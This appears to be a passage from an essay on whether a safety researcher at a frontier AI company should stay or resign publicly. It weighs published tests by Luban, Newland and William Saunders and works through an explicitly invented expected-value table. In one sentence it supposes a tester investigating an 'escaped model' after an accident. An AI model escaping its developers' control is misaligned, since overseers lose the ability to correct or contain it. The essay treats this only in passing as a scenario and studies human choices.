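Shapira proposed a way to weaken this effect without giving up access. He said he would feel less guilty about working at Anthropic if he could say on his public profile that he worked there but that somebody should stop the company. Recruits could insist on such terms together, while the company still wanted to hire them. The company might gain by looking open-minded enough to employ its critics, but it would find it harder to present their employment as approval. Mara's chief executive, who offered her ten more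 testers in return for her silence, would be unlikely to agree to such terms.

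## How should an insider decide whether to stay?

Mara has to decide whether to stay on her current terms, because her chief executive is unlikely to offer better ones. Three people have published tests she can apply to herself: Luban, who studied two officials who stayed; Newland, who stayed in government and came to regret it; and William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI.

### Reasons to quit and conditions for staying

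At the end of his study of Lösener and Moltke, Luban lists four reasons why an official might have to quit:

1. She can't do any good by staying.
2. Resigning in protest would do some good, perhaps because others would follow.
3. Staying would corrupt her judgement.
4. Her presence would contribute to the moral breakdown of the people around her.

He thinks none of these reasons applied to either man. For example, he found no historical evidence that anyone would have followed them out. The second reason is stronger for Mara, because she can tell a newspaper why she is leaving, which neither man could safely have done.

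If none of the four applies, Luban thinks an official may stay as long as she keeps trying to do some good or prevent some particular harm. If she becomes complacent, she loses her excuse for being there. This is hard because resisting can feel like disloyalty to colleagues and to professional duty. She also needs great confidence in her own judgement. And she needs allies, or at least silent sympathisers, because without them she will have too little room to resist. If she has none, Luban agrees with Arendt that she should leave.

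Mara can check the last condition by trying to name her allies. When Moltke lost an argument, he could take it to an admiral. If Mara can't name anyone with authority over releases who would back her, and her own team wouldn't join her in refusing to sign a report, she probably doesn't meet the condition.

### How much room she used, and how much she gave her leaders

Newland applied something close to these conditions at the Justice Department. She regularly asked herself whether it was time to leave, and for two years she decided it was not. She now thinks that answer was wrong, so she proposes also asking whether the official could have resisted much more than she did, and whether her staying gave the leaders more freedom to act.

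Newland uses the first question to compare what an official did with what the official could have done. Without that comparison, people who eagerly served a bad government can call themselves heroes because somebody else might have been worse. She thinks her own case was easy to judge, because the department gave her an award when it might have dismissed her.

The question is harder to answer in advance, since the only certain way to find the limit of what the chief executive will accept is to cross it. Mara could approach it gradually, for example by asking for a two-week delay over one fault, then a two-month delay over a worse one, and then refusing to sign a report. If the chief executive has granted everything she has asked for, she has probably asked for too little.

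The second question is how much the public and political elite will let leaders get away with. Newland argues that competent staff do most to prop up a leader when his support is weakest, as she thinks Trump's was in 2017. When he is secure, staying may be the better decision. An AI company's support is likely to be weakest just after an accident, which is also when a tester feels most needed. If Mara stays to investigate an escaped model, she may prevent another escape, but she may also help the company through the one month when legislators would have restricted it.

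### Principles from a former OpenAI researcher

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders draws on his three years at OpenAI, where his teams prepared for AI more capable than people. He distrusts decisions based only on which option has the best expected outcome, because the person deciding may have bad information, or colleagues may have influenced her without her noticing. He prefers rules that limit the damage if she is wrong.

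His first two principles concern decisions that might cause a disaster. Decision-makers should seek the broadest legitimate authority they can, and should not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. The next four apply to anyone in a race, who should write down the conditions under which they would stop, keep checking how close their rivals really are, judge how bad it would be if a rival won, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. The seventh is to give no power to people or structures that nobody can hold accountable.

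The eighth is to notice when you can't uphold your own principles. Saunders lists warning signs: leaders keep you in the dark or isolate you from power, bad decisions go uncorrected, nobody seriously considers alternatives, and you don't trust the people in charge or see anyone who could hold them to account. He finds it hard to know what is right in that situation, but thinks leaving is the safest default.

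He wrote most of this for companies and governments, but it fits an insider quite well. He defines racing as justifying an otherwise bad action by saying it is better for you to win than for someone else to. Mara reasons the same way about her successor, so she also needs stopping conditions and accurate information about her rival.

Saunders's second principle would demand a lot of Mara. He thinks imposing a serious risk isn't justified if the benefits are only 1.1 times the harms, but might be if they are ten times the harms, provided the estimates aren't off by a factor of ten. Few safety jobs could pass that test, and someone who applied it strictly would turn down some work that does good. But the test is reasonable when estimates are as uncertain as Mara's.

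His own record shows that an insider can win an argument and still have good reason to leave. When OpenAI was drafting its preparedness framework, which grades how dangerous a model is, the first version did not say whether the company would release a model it knew to be in the worst category, "Critical". A senior executive asked him, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several others objected, and OpenAI committed not to release models rated High or Critical unless it could reduce the risk. But the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers, and Saunders eventually resigned. By his account, many or all of the people who spoke up have since left too.

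### An estimate for Mara

Mara learns from these tests what to look for, but not how to weigh a little influence inside the company against a small chance of changing something from outside. A rough calculation can help, as long as she remembers that all the figures are invented.

Suppose an insider who stays would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points more than her successor would. Her good name also helps the company raise money and avoid regulation, which increases the risk by 0.01 points, so staying lowers it by 0.03 points overall. If she leaves publicly, there is a 5 per cent chance that she adds enough to outside pressure to lower the risk by 0.5 points, an expected reduction of 0.025 points. Leaving quietly is the baseline of zero, because her successor takes over.

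Staying wins by 0.005 points. With eight billion lives at stake, that is 400,000 lives in expectation, which sounds decisive until she changes the assumptions:

| Assumption | Value of staying | Value of leaving publicly | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.03 | 0.025 | Staying |
| Her name does twice the harm (0.02) | 0.02 | 0.025 | Leaving |
| She has half the influence (0.02) | 0.01 | 0.025 | Leaving |
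| Her next job lowers the risk by 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.035 | Leaving |
| The public is alarmed: her name does 0.02 of harm, and her warning has a 10 per cent chance | 0.02 | 0.05 | Leaving |
| The public is not interested: her name does 0.005 of harm, and her warning has a 1 per cent chance | 0.035 | 0.005 | Staying |

The original answer also changes if Mara's warning has a 7 per cent chance of working instead of 5. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within two percentage points, so she can't rely on the calculation to decide what to do, though she can use it to find which facts would change her mind.

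The last two rows apply Newland's second question. Public alarm makes Mara's name more useful to the company and her resignation more damaging to it, so both figures shift in favour of leaving. The best time for her to resign publicly may therefore be when her colleagues most want her to stay.

The row about her next job is also realistic, because a safety researcher who leaves can keep working on safety. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance work, is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, according to 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*.

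Mara can also stay now and leave later, which is a reason to stay if she will learn more in the meantime. But waiting has a downside. 80,000 Hours warns staff at the leading companies that their influence "may disappear soon". With a margin this small, she could reasonably stay for one more release, find out how much influence she has, and then decide again.

### What the estimate leaves out

Some objections to staying do not depend on whether it would do more good than harm. If Mara had to sign a report she believed was false, she could be right to refuse even if signing would do more good, because the lie would be hers. She should also refuse a rotten compromise, or a promise of silence she had no right to give, even if it would gain her more influence. It makes sense to settle these questions before estimating the benefits and harms of staying, because a large enough estimated benefit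 can make almost any objection seem minor.

Mara's figures are probably biased towards staying. Like Lösener, she may overrate her influence and assume too readily that her successor would be worse. Both mistakes would inflate the 0.04 she assigns to staying, as would her salary, her friendships at work and her wish to believe that the last few years were worthwhile. If she cut her estimate of her influence by a quarter to allow for this, staying would be worth 0.02, and leaving publicly would be the better choice.

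An insider can also err towards leaving. If she is exhausted or angry, she may overestimate what her resignation would achieve, and the resignations she remembers are the ones that made the news. A 5 per cent chance of lowering the risk by half a percentage point may be too high an estimate for an unknown researcher. She should ask someone who disagrees with her to estimate both numbers.

### Safeguards for someone who stays

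**Objecting aloud** has indirect experimental support. Luban cites a 1969 experiment by Serge Moscovici and colleagues, in which a minority who consistently gave the wrong colour for a slide influenced some of the majority's answers. He thinks minorities may be especially influential when some of the majority privately agree with them. But naming colours is much easier than opposing a chief executive, and the participants weren't risking their salaries.

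**A confidant outside the company** should be someone whose income and friendships do not depend on it. Luban supports his point that calm colleagues reassure one another with a 1968 study by John Darley and Bibb Latané, which found that people were less likely to help in an emergency when they thought others were present too. An outsider can't see Mara's calm colleagues, so what she tells him may alarm him more easily. The study did not test whether having a confidant improves decisions, so it provides only a plausible reason for this advice. Mara can discuss her limits and doubts with him without revealing technical secrets.

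In his third principle, Saunders recommends **writing down limits in advance**. In *when would you leave anthropic notes*, lovkush goes further, arguing that employees who take catastrophic risk seriously, or who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, are obliged to state publicly and regularly what would make them leave, and ideally to leave when it happens. A public limit is more embarrassing to abandon than a private one. The company also learns from it exactly how far it can go without losing the employee.

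The historical evidence for written limits is discouraging. Dutch officials had a written rule against deportation, but most did little to stop it, partly because the Germans led up to it in stages. So Mara's limits should cover early stages and leave little to judgement. "I will leave if the company becomes reckless" is too vague to be useful. Much better limits would be "I will leave if it releases a model that failed a test we had agreed on" or "I will leave if I am shut out of two release meetings in a row".

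**A review date** is not binding, and Newland's experience suggests that it is not enough by itself. She reviewed her decision regularly and still stayed longer than she now thinks right. The review would probably work better if Mara's confidant held a copy of her limits and asked her about each one. Mara should tie the date to the company's releases, not to the vesting of her shares, because there will nearly always be another batch of shares to wait for.

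**Savings** make it possible to act on the other safeguards. Jacob Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving early, told Axios he no longer had anything to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Researchers who had resigned over safety before him, particularly from Google, had usually worked at their companies for years and presumably received their shares. In *What if AI safety employees unionised*, a commenter struggles to imagine many employees giving up unvested options.

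Newland had no family to support and knew she could find other work, which made it easier for her to argue with her superiors. These cases suggest that money keeps some people in their jobs, though they don't prove that savings make people braver. If Mara lives on half her pay for two years, she will have saved enough to live the same way for two more. Newland suggests that law schools pay "salary bridges" to lawyers who leave early in a bad administration, and that employers promise not to hold a poor reference against them. AI safety charities and universities could make the same offers to researchers.

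**A record of objections and results** has the best historical support. Moltke's recorded dissent reached an admiral who acted on it, and investigators used emails from the time to establish what the American Psychological Association had done. A contributor to *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked* argues that even employees who can't prevent a disaster can leave a paper trail of their concerns. A record would also give Mara a better estimate of her influence than her memory could. Suppose the company accepted 13 of the 20 objections she made in a year, but only one of those 13 delayed a release. She would have influence over small repairs but hardly any over the decisions that worry her most.

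### How the answer depends on the leader and the job

The 0.04 figure assumes a chief executive who does not mind whether AI replaces humanity. He will accept cheap repairs but will agree to anything expensive only under threat. A bad test result might change the mind of a leader who fears replacement but races anyway, so under him Mara's influence could be 0.06 and staying would be worth 0.05, twice the value of leaving publicly. She would have to watch for signs that he was persuading her to support the race.

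If the leader wanted AI to replace humanity, her influence might fall to 0.01 and the harm from her good name might be 0.02, which would make staying worse than leaving quietly. Her reliable testing would serve his plan, and anything she told the public about his aims would be more newsworthy. The main reason to stay would be to gather evidence for the authorities, and her stay should be as short as possible.

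Whether an insider should stay depends at least as much on the job as on the leader. An engineer who trains more powerful models usually adds to the danger by doing her job well, so she should normally leave or move to a safety team, even under a well-meaning leader. A spokesman catches no faults and mostly reassures people, so he has a case for staying only if he can tell the public things the company would rather not say.

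Safety jobs offer the strongest case for staying, but people dispute even that. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that most safety work at these companies enables or excuses the building of larger models while leaving the hard problems unsolved. The contributor who recommended a paper trail replies that it is far from obvious that such work is only ceremonial, and expects engineers to take the risks more seriously if they eat lunch every day with somebody who is worried. That is plausible if the worried person talks about the risks, but her presence may reassure the engineers if she keeps quiet. Instead of relying on either generalisation, Mara can ask what her last three projects changed, and whether the company would have released its models any later without them.

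### Leaving quietly or publicly

Another point from the discussion of unions is that employees who resign lose all their bargaining power with their employer. So before she leaves, Mara should tell the chief executive what would make her stay, and ask whether any colleagues would leave with her. If she thinks the company would tolerate it, she could also criticise it publicly while keeping her job, as Evan Hubinger did at Anthropic.

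A quiet exit ends an insider's part in the work and spares colleagues trouble. Saunders originally planned to leave mostly quietly, to avoid causing problems for people who still thought it was worth staying. He already distrusted OpenAI's leaders before he resigned, and the non-disparagement agreement he received on leaving confirmed his fears and destroyed his remaining trust. He pointed out that the company could have fired a dissenting safety adviser and then pressured that person not to speak, even to the government.

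Leaving quietly is reasonable if Mara knows nothing important that the public doesn't, or if speaking would expose a colleague who confided in her. It may also suit someone moving to a regulator that values discretion. It is much harder to defend if she has evidence of a danger that others could still prevent. In that case she can report it to the authorities and stay silent in public while they investigate.

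If she speaks publicly, she should be specific. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) calls Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter cryptic and notes that he did not say why he was leaving. Someone who writes a letter like that gives up the privacy of a quiet exit without telling anyone what to change. Mara would do better to say what she saw, what she only fears, and which decision the company or the government should make. Newland did this when she wrote in the Washington Post, soon after leaving, that her job had become incompatible with the responsibilities in her oath.

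Mara can't control how much attention she gets. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post, and that the chief executives' calls for a slowdown raised it further. She might publish in a week when nobody is paying attention, so she should choose a statement she would be glad to have made even if it changed nothing.

Her duty of confidentiality limits what she can say, but she can still speak about some things. She should not publish code, training methods or the details of an unfixed security flaw, since criminals and rival developers could use them. She should also keep junior colleagues' private remarks confidential. She can usually give her own reasons for leaving without revealing secrets. If her contract allows it, she can also say that the company overruled her team's advice, without describing the flaw. Her promise of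 confidentiality matters because colleagues and investors relied on it. It has much less moral force when keeping it would hide a grave danger from the people exposed to it, although a court may still enforce it.

The line between a secret and an opinion is often unclear, so Newland wants charities to offer free consultations that help former staff work out what they may lawfully share. Mara should take her contract and any exit agreement to an independent lawyer before she resigns, while she can still negotiate. She should not take any company documents until the lawyer has told her what she may keep. If the company offers her money on her last day to sign a promise of silence, she can take the agreement home unsigned.
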